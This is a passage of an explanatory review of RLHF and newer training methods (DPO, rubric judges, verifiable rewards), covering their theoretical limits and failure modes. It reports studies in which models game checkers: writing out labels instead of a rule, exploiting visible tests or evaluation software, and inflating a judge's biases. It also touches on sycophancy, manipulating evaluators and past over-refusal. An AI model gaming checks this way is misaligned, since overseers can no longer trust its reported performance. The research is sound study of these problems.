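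Despite its name, representativeness is defined only by how closely a system's estimate matches the population average. Suppose a policy is worth 1 to 90% of people and 0 to the other 10%. The average is 0.9, so a system that gives that estimate is perfectly representative by this definition, even though the policy does nothing for the minority. A policy worth 0.9 to everyone would get the same result.

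Estimating an average is also cheap. For values between 0 and 1 and independent samples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size:

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

where α is the permitted chance of a larger error. For one fixed policy, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, n is about 18,400, whether the population is a town or the whole world. Checking a million policies at once, each fixed in advance, would take only about 88,000 samples. By the same formula, 1,000 samples give an error of about 0.04. Sahoo and colleagues estimate the error of current systems at about 0.3 with roughly that many samples, so most of their figure must come from something other than sample size.

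One plausible source is who gives the feedback. Hoeffding's inequality requires random sampling from the population, and a million evaluators from one country would still give only that country's average. A stricter definition could also raise the number of samples required. Estimating a separate average for each of 1,000 groups would take about 18.4 million samples, within the range Sahoo and colleagues give. But this total grows in proportion to the number of groups, not exponentially.

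The exponential must therefore depend on assumptions about context or robustness. Suppose 30 yes-or-no features describe each situation, which allows about a billion combinations. If preferences in each combination could be unrelated to those in every other, a system would have to learn the preferences for each combination separately. If each feature simply added to or subtracted from a reply's value, 31 numbers would describe all the preferences. Real preferences are more complicated, but a language model starts out knowing a lot about how situations resemble one another. A lower bound for RLHF would have to show that no such structure helps enough.

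Sahoo and colleagues say in their abstract that they "prove" the bound, but they are more cautious in their limitations section, where they describe "complexity sketches" based on worst-case reasoning that may overstate the difficulty in particular settings. They report no measurements of where current systems fall within the trilemma, and they say these systems have a lot of room to improve before reaching any theoretical limit.

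The trilemma's figure for current practice is too low for at least some major systems. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reports that the company itself collected about 1.4 million comparisons, at least 140 times the trilemma's range. That is still well short of 10 million, and because one evaluator may supply thousands of comparisons, the total does not show how many people took part. The complaint about narrow groups of evaluators may therefore be right, but it concerns recruitment and does not depend on an exponential bound.

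### Possible failures and actual ones

When their assumptions hold, these proofs show that no guarantee exists. A developer cannot infer from a rising proxy reward alone that a model is improving, or from a good average that it serves every group. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using reward learning to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

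Proving that a proxy can fail does not establish how often or how severely it will. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for several environments and optimised them. Reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings. The strict definition would almost certainly class all nine proxies as hackable, so the researchers could not have used it to predict which five would fail.

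Skalse and colleagues suggest making the definition more informative by either ignoring reversals that lower true reward by less than some threshold or weighting each reversal by the probability that training will encounter it. That probability depends on how training moves from one policy to the next, and their theorem makes no assumptions about this.

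## Which criticisms carry over to newer training methods

Most critical reviews of RLHF describe the training of 2022 and 2023, when human labels and a single reward model largely determined how a chatbot behaved. Nathan Lambert, who also co-wrote a history of RLHF's assumptions, traces how the standard recipe has changed since then in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on about 10,000 examples, fitted a reward model on 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that Lambert helped build, was trained on about a million mostly synthetic examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers could be checked automatically.

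DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, shifted the emphasis to that last stage. Its developers ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers until the gains stopped, and used preference reward models only at the end, alongside more checkable problems. Several 2026 models were made by training separate specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then training one final model to match them. Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of a longer process. This account comes mainly from open models, because the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their full training recipes.

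### Three newer methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. For a prompt x, a chosen reply y_c and a rejected reply y_r, it minimises

−log σ( β · log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry rule. In words, the loss falls when training raises the chosen reply's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected reply's. The formula comes from reading the equation for RLHF's best policy backwards. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal β · log(π / π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt. The constant cancels when two replies are compared, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward model. Among DPO's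 relatives, IPO changes the loss to limit overfitting to noisy labels, and ORPO does without the reference model.

AI feedback replaces the human evaluator with a language model. In Constitutional AI, the model first criticises and revises its own answers against principles from a written list, and developers fine-tune it on the final revisions. A model then compares pairs of replies against a principle, and its choices serve as preference labels for ordinary RLHF. A newer variant gives each prompt its own rubric, usually also written by a language model. The rubric lists weighted criteria, and a judge model marks each one as met or not met. For the stained jumper, a rubric might give 5 points for blotting, 3 for cold water and 2 for a warning against bleach. A reply that meets only the first two criteria earns a reward of 8/10.

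Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards uses a program to score outputs. The program might compare a final answer with a known one or run code against tests, and it typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This removes the need for human ratings and for a reward model trained on them. However, the method only works for tasks that a program can check in this way, which include many in mathematics and programming but not, for example, giving advice about a jumper.

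### Where the evaluator's problems go

DPO trains on the same labels as RLHF, so it keeps every problem with them, including those from evaluators who were tired, saw too little or held a minority view. It also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. With unlimited comparisons and a perfectly flexible policy, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy and so favour the same replies when people disagree.

Using a language model as the judge avoids errors caused by boredom, and *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* cites an estimate that it ranks outputs at a tenth of the cost of human evaluators. But it also replaces the separate errors of many people with the recurring errors of one model. Lambert cites studies in which language models judged inconsistently and rated their own replies above those of other models. This self-preference is more harmful than the inconsistency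 because collecting more labels does not average it out.

Partial observability is less of a problem if the judge can read a log that no person would finish. But a judge that reads the whole log may still check it badly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a judge credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. GPT-5.4 classified about 35% of them as cases where the judge treated something absent or unstated as present. With the jumper rubric, this would mean crediting a reply with warning against bleach because it recommended only detergent.

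The criticism that human evaluators have a limited view of what they judge also applies to automatic checks. A program that compares only final answers does not check the reasoning behind them, and *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites research in which such checks rewarded correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Automatic checks are a clearer improvement over human evaluation on difficult tasks, because a good set of tests can expose a bug that no reader would find.

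Under all three methods, people still choose what to reward. Written principles make that choice easier to inspect than thousands of unexplained labels do, and Anthropic has experimented with principles drawn up by outside groups, but someone still has to select the final list and settle conflicts between its items. With verifiable rewards, developers decide which tasks to include and what counts as a pass. Arithmetic leaves no room for minority views, but people can disagree about whether a coding assistant should favour short programs or readable ones, and tests of correctness reward neither quality.

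### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, but Lambert stresses that it still learns a reward, stored in the policy's probabilities, which leaves something to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three methods over-optimised, with consistent trends across different KL budgets. The researchers lacked the resources to test larger models, so the result does not show how current ones behave.

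The loss shows one way this can go wrong. Suppose β is 1 and training makes the chosen reply four times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected reply a quarter as likely. The ratio between the two changes is 16, which corresponds to a predicted 94% preference for the chosen reply. Training could reach the same ratio, and so the same loss, by making the chosen reply half as likely as under the reference model and the rejected reply 1/32 as likely. Lambert reports that in practice DPO often lowers both probabilities. The lost probability has to go to other replies, including ones no evaluator compared. He adds that the exact impact is not well known.

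Ordinary DPO also learns from a fixed set of replies, often written by other models, so nothing scores the new replies that the policy starts to favour. Online versions address this by sampling fresh replies during training and collecting preferences on them, but this brings back some of the complexity that DPO was meant to avoid.

### Exploiting a model judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

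J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the reply's real quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as favoring length or agreement, and ε is random error. Reward hacking raises B instead of r_true.

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much of the gain was false. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with a rubric. They compared two judges with a stronger reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

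| Judge used in training | Medical, new credits rejected | Science, new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the weaker judge kept gaining reward while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, that policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the other policy improved until the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weaker judge on the medical prompts. The panel is only a stronger reference, since its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Any blind spot shared by all three members would go undetected.

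The stronger judge made about a seventh as many false credits, of much the same kinds, so a better judge reduces this part of the problem. A better judge did not help where the rubric left something out. Judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the model it started from, but strong judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. Training had made answers more complete by the rubric's criteria, but the judges without it found them less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes describes this kind of trade-off, although here the loss was limited and nobody optimised to an extreme.

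Changing the reward during training makes it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. For models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another, and narrowed the gap between those scores and the training judge's.

### Passing the check without doing the task

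A model trained with verifiable rewards can exploit them by giving a wrong answer that the checker accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives two examples from programming. A checker may run only the tests that the model can see, or it may accept printed output as evidence that a program works. Either can reward code that doesn't do what it is supposed to do.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026) documents this in reasoning tasks. The models had to find a logical rule that explained a set of labelled examples. Many instead wrote out the label of each example, which satisfied a checker that tested only whether the output reproduced the labels. To expose the shortcut, the researchers used a stricter checker that also tested the output on a version of the task with the same logical structure but altered surface details, where only a real rule would still work. They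 found the shortcut in models trained on verifiable rewards, such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which had no such training. Those models differ in many other ways, but controlled training runs also point to this training as the cause. Training against the simple checker produced the shortcut, and training against the stricter one eliminated it.

Li and colleagues examined when training strengthens a wrong answer that a checker accepts. They used a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 64 single-digit multiplication problems, so they could calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so the number of errors in the checker was the same in every run. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others several problems or all 64 shared the same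 one.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong and the model was right 44% of the time. Over ten runs with each arrangement, training had these average effects:

| Accepted wrong answer | Rewarded answers that were wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different for every problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same for all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters to answer every problem. If a wrong answer passes on one problem and fails on 63, training mostly makes it less likely. If it passes on every problem, nothing makes it less likely. When each problem had its own parameters, the pattern disappeared.

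The ten runs averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below the starting level of about 13%. At the next higher learning rate, however, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by 60 percentage points, with an increase in all ten runs. The checker's reward came close to its best value at both learning rates, so a developer who watched only that reward could not have distinguished them.

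The model in this experiment is too small to show much about how often large ones cheat, but the results suggest that counting a checker's mistakes is a poor way to judge its safety. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on whether they removed mistakes that the model tended to repeat. An error in a single answer key may do almost no harm, but if a grader accepts any program that prints "all tests passed", a model can use the same shortcut on every task.

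*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports experiments on tasks where the researchers knew the true reward of every output. Training on the exact reward led to higher true reward than training on a deliberately degraded check in every replication run, and the difference was significant in most.

### The failures compared

The table applies to each method used alone. In practice developers combine them, so a failure that one stage avoids can enter at another.

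| Failure | DPO | AI feedback | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless evaluators | Kept | Removed, but the judge's consistent biases take their place | Removed |
| Evaluator sees only part of what happened | Kept | Reduced if the judge can read the full record | Moved to the check, which may see only the result |
| Tasks too hard to judge | Kept | Moved to the judge model | Removed where a sound check exists |
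| Labels that misstate what people want | Kept | Moved to the principles or rubric | Moved to the choice of tasks and tests |
| One score for people who disagree | Kept | Moved to whoever writes the principles | Absent where there is one right answer |
| Reward model misgeneralises | Moved into the policy | Moved to the judge model | Removed |
| Reward hacking | Kept | Kept, and severe with a weak judge | Kept wherever the check accepts wrong answers |
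| Sycophancy | Kept | Kept if the judge favours agreement | No reward for it on checked answers |
| Narrower range of outputs | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Policy fails in new conditions | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The criticisms in the last two rows apply even when the check is perfect. Li and colleagues note that when two answers earn the same reward, ordinary gradient training favours the one that was already more likely. Variety therefore shrinks even though neither answer is better. On new conditions, Lambert describes a study in which reinforcement learning did much better than imitation (supervised fine-tuning). Models learned to navigate city streets with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence for reinforcement learning, but it covers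 only one kind of change.

The table suggests testing any criticism of RLHF by checking whether the problem persists when developers change the method. A problem that disappears, such as careless evaluators, came from the part they replaced. One that survives every change, such as reward hacking, comes from learning from an imperfect signal, and it is a mistake to blame RLHF for it. Persistence under DPO is weak evidence, because DPO shares so much with RLHF. Verifiable rewards are a more informative comparison because they remove both the human judgement and the learned score, and reward hacking still occurs when the check is flawed.

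Ulurmak and Kurban extend the comparison beyond training to benchmark scores, which can also rise when the ability they are supposed to measure does not. They cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on frontier models that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of completing the task. They treat these cases as examples, not as estimates of how often models do this.

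### Whether the catalogue is out of date

Defenders of the newer methods can argue that much of the 2023 catalogue describes a stage of training that matters less each year. For mathematics and code, developers no longer need to depend on tired evaluators to notice errors. Some well-known problems have also faded. Lambert argues that RLHF itself was wrongly blamed for models' refusals of innocent requests in 2023. He attributes the refusals to system prompts and developers' guidelines for the data, and says they became less prominent as the industry narrowed the range of harms it tried to prevent.

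The best evidence for this view comes from training with imperfect checkers. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance stayed within one point of training on clean verdicts even when up to 20% of the checker's verdicts were wrong. They also cite a preregistered comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, which suggested that the model could already write the same wrong programs before training. Theory also supports this view. With a reward of 0 or 1, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the proportion of wrong answers among them doesn't change.

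Training can make a rewarded wrong answer more common even when the share of rewarded answers that are wrong stays the same. Suppose a model answers 6 × 7 correctly 30% of the time and gives a wrong answer that is also rewarded 3% of the time. At a β of 0.2, the best policy gives the right answer about 90% of the time and the rewarded wrong one about 9%. One in eleven rewarded answers is wrong both before and after training, but users see that error three times as often afterward. They also get the right answer three times as often, so a developer might reasonably accept the tradeoff.

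Other experiments that Li and colleagues cite found the opposite, including one in which reinforcement learning amplified hacking that a small amount of contaminated training data had introduced. They hypothesize that the studies disagree because their checkers err in different patterns. Scattered errors mostly cancel out, as evaluators' random slips do, while training strengthens an error that the model can repeat across many prompts. If they are right, training tolerates random errors but not systematic ones.

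The claim of obsolescence also applies only to tasks whose answers can be verified. Training models to answer questions about a stained jumper, a medical worry or a quarrel with a friend still depends on preference labels or a judge model. Lambert reports that companies still regard their human data as a major technical advantage. He still considers over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF".

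## From a definition of alignment to one fallible tool

Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in a book that teaches readers how to carry out RLHF. These positions are consistent, because engineers use many tools with known faults. People can therefore agree that a failure exists and still disagree about what it implies. Method surveys and textbooks mostly describe a failure in order to introduce a technique that reduces it. Critical reviewers more often treat it as a reason to doubt that RLHF can deliver alignment. Both groups discuss over-optimisation and disagreement between evaluators, so these two failures allow a fair comparison.

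### The same failures in surveys and reviews

Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty often teaches a language model to write nonsense that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) mentions this to explain why developers add the penalty, and Wang, Zhong and colleagues gave over-optimisation as the reason in their 2023 survey. Casper and colleagues use the same observation to support the general claim that strong optimisation of an imperfect measure tends to damage the goal behind it. Both uses are sound, but nonsense is easy to notice. Casper and colleagues worry more about failures that people struggle to notice, which training for approval tends to produce. For example, confident but wrong advice to bleach a wool jumper is ordinary English, so a model can give it without moving far from the reference model and incurring a large KL penalty.

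The two texts also differ over what can go wrong when a model knows more than its evaluators. *Deep Learning for Physicists* warns that feedback could limit the model's capability by discouraging creative outputs that evaluators don't understand. Casper and colleagues are concerned about oversight, because evaluators will approve outputs they cannot judge. Both problems can occur in one training run, since an evaluator who cannot follow a proof may reject a correct one and accept a wrong one.

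Kaufmann and colleagues use over-optimisation as an argument *for* RLHF. Their examples are agents trained on hand-written rewards, including some that left a game early to avoid losing points. People can correct a learned reward as the agent changes, which a fixed formula does not allow. But Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or may exploit errors in their judgement. They call RLHF "an important early step" towards aligning agents with human values, which is close to the critics' position.

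They are less cautious in their criteria for choosing papers, which cover methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". This is a reasonable way to limit a survey, but as a definition of alignment it would leave no way to describe feedback that is wrong about the objective.

In *RLHF*, Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025) call RLHF the standard for aligning language models, but acknowledge that reward models drift and that policies exploit them. In response, they describe a newer method that improves the reward model without new human labels. One model writes candidate answers and the reward model scores them. When the scores for a pair are uncertain, several other models debate it until they agree on a label, and the reward model then trains on those labels. They report that one such loop raised a score on RewardBench from 75 to 88. Their bibliography names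 the wrong authors for DPO, so this figure needs checking against the original work.

Even if the figure is right, the loop is a weak defence against over-optimisation. It reviews only the pairs with uncertain scores, but an over-optimised reply often gets a high score from the reward model with no sign of uncertainty. Sharma, Mehta and Raina do recommend adding human relabelling so that outsiders can audit the process.

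The texts differ more sharply over disagreement between evaluators, because there may be no correct answer for a better method to find. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) shares the critics' complaint that standard training ignores the information in disagreement. Its method estimates a "ground-truth" label for each pair and a reliability score for each evaluator, and uses those scores to control how strongly each comparison changes the model. The researchers report that this improved robustness and alignment performance in models of up to eight billion parameters. They add that larger models may tolerate noise better but will not remove systematic conflicts between evaluators.

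The approach makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness, but it can treat a difference in taste as a lack of skill. Suppose four evaluators always prefer a detailed reply about the stained jumper and a fifth always prefers a short one. If the estimated truth follows the majority, the fifth evaluator is marked wrong every time and gets the lowest reliability score, despite being consistent.

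Sharma, Mehta and Raina recognise that most training follows the norms of a majority culture, and they again respond with methods. One method adds a separate reward component for each culture and uses a tag for the user to select one. In another, two models argue for opposing readings of a cultural norm and a third model picks the winner. Another method trains a model on preferences in 23 languages, but GPT-4 supplied the scores, so it covers more languages without asking more people what they want. These methods may well give users better answers, but someone must still define the groups, as with any group reward.

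Of the textbooks, Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to the critics' view. Bista cites Casper and colleagues, accepts that some tasks may have no single correct preference, and states that RLHF does not enforce hard constraints. But a table in the same chapter lists conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness as "preference-data error" and gives more specific guidelines as the remedy. Such guidelines would make the labels more consistent, but only because the developer had decided which of the two should take priority.

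Casper and colleagues recommend several of the same fixes, including models of individual evaluators and better ways to combine their preferences, but they add that none of these can align one system with groups whose views conflict. In their view, democracies also generally fail to satisfy everyone's preferences but tend to be more acceptable than less democratic alternatives. RLHF would then be judged by whether people can accept how it combines their preferences, which no measure of prediction accuracy can show.

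### The argument in premises

Critics rarely set out their objection to the word "alignment" step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. A system is aligned to the extent that it does what people intend.
2. RLHF trains a policy to raise the score from a model that predicts people's ratings.
3. Ratings can differ from what people intend, predictions can differ from ratings, and a policy can behave differently in use than it did in training.
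4. So success at RLHF is not what "alignment" means, and it does not guarantee alignment.

The conclusion follows, since it requires only that the gaps in the third premise are possible, and researchers have observed all of them. It does not imply that RLHF leaves a model no better aligned than before. A trained model can even match people's intent better than its labels did, because a reward model averages out evaluators' random mistakes.

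The second premise describes RLHF with a separate reward model, but the argument also applies to DPO, which learns from the same labels and can also over-optimise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how an evaluator's state of mind can also make those labels depart from intent. If working conditions systematically change that state, the labels will reflect the change as well as the preference. For example, evaluators near the end of a long shift might all start to favour short replies.

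The first premise is the easiest to dispute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) defines alignment as getting models to follow the requests, preferences and values of "humans or of humanity", which covers several targets that can conflict. Defining alignment as satisfying the preferences people express would bring the target much closer to the ratings. But the reward model could still mispredict those preferences, and the policy could still fail in new conditions. Every gap would disappear only if alignment meant a high score from the reward model, and by that definition the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments became more aligned while their replies got worse.

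A high reward score can still be evidence of alignment before models are trained on that score, but it can stop being evidence afterwards. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models behave well, and 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones get a high score. A high score then raises the chance that a model is good from 50% to 75%. If the developer trains all the candidates on that score until 99% of both the good and the bad ones get a high score, training may have turned some bad candidates into good ones, but the score no longer helps to tell them apart. Bista advises never evaluating an RLHF system only with the reward model that trained it, and recommends fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts and factual checks instead.

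### Objections to the argument

Defenders can reply that "alignment" in a survey names an engineering task, much as "machine learning" names a set of techniques without making a claim about minds. If every reader understood the word this way, the critics would have little to object to.

Problems arise when an author moves from the narrow meaning of alignment to the broad one, as Sharma, Mehta and Raina do. They first describe the task as making text follow people's "stylistic and behavioral preferences". Later they discuss a method that leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small second model to rewrite its prompts. They report that it reached 92% of the win rate of full RLHF on AlpacaEval, and conclude that it enables "safe, efficient alignment". But AlpacaEval tests which replies a judge prefers, not whether the method is safe.

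A stronger reply is that hardly anyone claims RLHF is sufficient. Kaufmann and colleagues do not, and neither did Bai and colleagues in 2022. Caputo quotes an OpenAI announcement from the same year saying that RLHF makes models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", which is a claim of improvement, not sufficiency. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues say that companies and researchers often claim that RLHF *ensures* that models conform to human values. But one of the papers they then cite calls RLHF a crucial technique for ensuring alignment, which does not imply that RLHF is enough by itself.

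The critics have a stronger case when they object to reliance on RLHF. Casper and colleagues warn against "relying heavily" on it to develop safe AI, and a company can rely heavily on RLHF without claiming that it is sufficient. Outsiders cannot tell from surveys whether a company does this, because it depends on what else the company does before release.

Critics also need to define alignment. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues call value alignment impossible from a purely technical point of view, because values differ between communities and change over time, and because no dataset can cover every situation in which they matter. If nothing could count as success, RLHF's failure to succeed is a weak criticism of it, since the same criticism applies equally to every other training method.

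Critics do not need a complete definition of alignment to identify clear failures. An assistant that praises a user's dangerous plan because users reward praise is misaligned on any plausible account. A definition matters more in disputed cases, such as whether a neutral answer about a politician is balanced or evasive. A critic who says that training produced the wrong answer in such a case has to say what the right answer would have been and for whom it would have been right.

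### From strategy to tool

Casper and colleagues distinguish between RLHF as an "alignment strategy" and as an "engineering tool". A tool has to do a particular job well enough to be worth using, and RLHF clearly does so for making chatbots follow instructions. A strategy has to provide a reason to believe that a system is safe. In the same training run, RLHF can succeed as a tool and fail as a strategy, for example by producing an assistant that users like but nobody has grounds to trust with medical decisions.

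Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper and the person most closely associated with RLHF, also held roughly this view. Casper and colleagues report that in 2023 he described RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on "more challenging alignment problems". His examples were debate and recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants trained on feedback to help them evaluate more capable systems. On this account, researchers needed RLHF to work before they could study what to do when people can no longer judge AI systems reliably.

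Caputo, a legal scholar, likewise separates alignment as a goal from RLHF as one of its technical tools. Caputo expects that "relatively slow and imprecise" methods like RLHF will not be enough for more powerful systems, and calls the use of one AI system to oversee another "alignment by proxy", because people then see the trained model only through its overseer.

### Safeguards that fail on different cases

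If RLHF is one fallible tool, developers need others. Casper and colleagues recommend defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. They compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Their suggestions cover the whole life of a model:

- Before fine-tuning, developers can use human feedback to filter or label the pretraining data, so that the model has less undesirable behaviour to unlearn.
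- During training, they can search for inputs that cause harmful outputs and train the model against them.
- Before release, they can have their own staff and outsiders test for dangerous abilities, and use interpretability research to examine how the model reaches its decisions.
- In use, they can flag unusual inputs and monitor for new problems.

The benefit of combining safeguards depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, only 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of harmful cases get past all three. If all three miss the same cases, 10% get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

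Real safeguards probably fall in between. Suppose 2% of harmful cases are of a kind that all three miss, such as errors too subtle for any person to notice, and their other misses are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall.

| Safeguards | Harmful cases that get through |
|---|---|
| Three that miss independently | 0.1% |
| Three with a shared 2% blind spot | 2.05% |
| The same three, plus a fourth of equal quality with the same blind spot | 2.00% |
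| The same three, plus an independent one that misses half of all cases | 1.03% |
| Three that miss exactly the same cases | 10% |

A small shared blind spot makes the three safeguards miss about 20 times as many harmful cases as they would if they failed independently. Adding another good safeguard of the same kind barely helps, while a poor one that fails for different reasons halves the remaining risk. Developers therefore have to measure the combined protection by running known harmful cases through all the safeguards together and counting how many get past, rather than by multiplying separate failure rates.

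Casper and colleagues admit that safeguards with unrelated failures may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems are common to machine learning in general. AI judges are one example. In three experiments they cite, people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases, so AI judges don't simply repeat human verdicts. But a disagreement doesn't show who was right. AI judges also learned from human-written text, and they have weaknesses that people lack, such as vulnerability to some adversarial attacks.

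The calculation also assumes that harmful cases arise independently of the safeguards, which may not hold under optimisation. If a developer uses a safety test as part of the reward, training will favour outputs that pass the test, including harmful ones that it misses. The miss rate measured before training may then be a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Attackers can also break the assumption by trying prompts until one gets through. Defence in depth has to deal mainly with the worst cases, and Casper and colleagues note that RLHF seems to improve average performance but that its effect on worst-case behaviour is unclear.

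Bista describes a system that uses human preferences for matters of judgement and formal methods for strict safety limits, so that its safeguards fail for different reasons. An assistant recommends changes to a computer network, such as rerouting traffic after a fault. Human operators compare its recommendations, and RLHF trains it towards advice that they find useful and well grounded in the network's measurements. A separate program then rejects any change that would break fixed limits on delay, data loss or bandwidth. This program may be wrong if its model of the network is wrong, but persuasive wording does not affect it.

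This division of labour works because engineers can write down what a network must not do. They could perhaps do the same for a few kinds of household advice, for example with a rule that blocks any recommendation to use bleach on wool. But they could not write such rules for most of what people ask a general chatbot, so the safeguards there again depend on human or AI judgement.

### What developers would disclose

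Outsiders can check for shared blind spots only if they know how a developer trained and tested the model. Casper and colleagues therefore list the details that companies should reveal to the public or to auditors when they use RLHF for high-stakes applications:

| What to disclose | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The pretraining process and data | Biases in the base model |
| How the company selected and trained evaluators | Malicious, unrepresentative or incapable evaluators |
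| How it chose the examples they judged | Unrepresentative examples, or poisoned data from public users |
| The type of feedback | Too little information in each label |
| Quality checks and consistency between evaluators | Careless labelling |
| The reward model's loss and its treatment of disagreement | Misspecification |
| Tests of the reward model, including attempts to break it | A reward that favours bad outputs |
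| Tests of the policy, including for risky abilities | Harmful behaviour, such as deceiving people |
| Internal and external audits | Risks that the company found or overlooked |
| Expected risks and likely failures | Poor preparation |
| Plans for monitoring and correction | Failures that would continue after release |

Casper and colleagues could identify a possible selection effect in the labels only because OpenAI and Anthropic had published details about their evaluators. OpenAI reported that roughly half of its evaluators for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi, that roughly half were aged 25 to 34, and that it had selected them for agreement with its researchers' judgements. Anthropic reported that 68% of the evaluators it hired were white, from an initial pool that was 82% white.

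Publishing everything could help others copy dangerous capabilities. Casper and colleagues answer that companies can usually describe their safety measures without revealing how to build the model, and can show sensitive details privately to auditors. They also want disclosure before problems arise. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI similar questions, but only in response to problems with ChatGPT.

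The list is limited as a safety measure because it covers what companies should describe and report but sets no standard that a model must meet. A company could disclose every item and still release a dangerous system. Casper and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as mandatory audits and a ban on deployment until a system meets critical standards, as with new medicines in the United States, but leave the details to others. They discuss evaluators' low pay elsewhere, but the list has no item for pay. The list also predates training on rubrics and automatic checks. For a model trained that way, an auditor would also need to see the rubrics, the judge model and the checking programs.

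### Safety as a property of the whole system

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues think extra technical safeguards are useful but do not address the main problem. They draw on system safety, a field that studies accidents in complex, partly automated systems. Its central assumption is that design choices about the model alone cannot make a system safe, so the analysis must also include how people use the system, whom it affects, and the organisations and rules around it.

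They take from this field what the engineer Nancy Leveson called the "curse of flexibility". Physical machines limit what designers can attempt, but software lets them add far more functions than they can safely manage. Leveson traces many serious accidents to software so complex that "nobody understands what the software should do or even what it should not do". A general-purpose chatbot is an extreme case because its developers cannot list its uses and so cannot write down what it must do in each.

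Some harms can arise even when feedback training succeeds. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that RLHF makes outputs more human-like, partly because evaluators reward helpful, natural conversation. The output "I'm sorry" suggests an emotional life that, in their view, the model lacks. Some users may therefore trust the model too much, or treat it as a confidant or romantic partner. Evaluators comparing two replies would have no reason to mark this down, since each reply looks friendly. The argument is plausible, but Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues do not measure how much of the effect comes from RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning on polite, first-person answers could also produce much of it.

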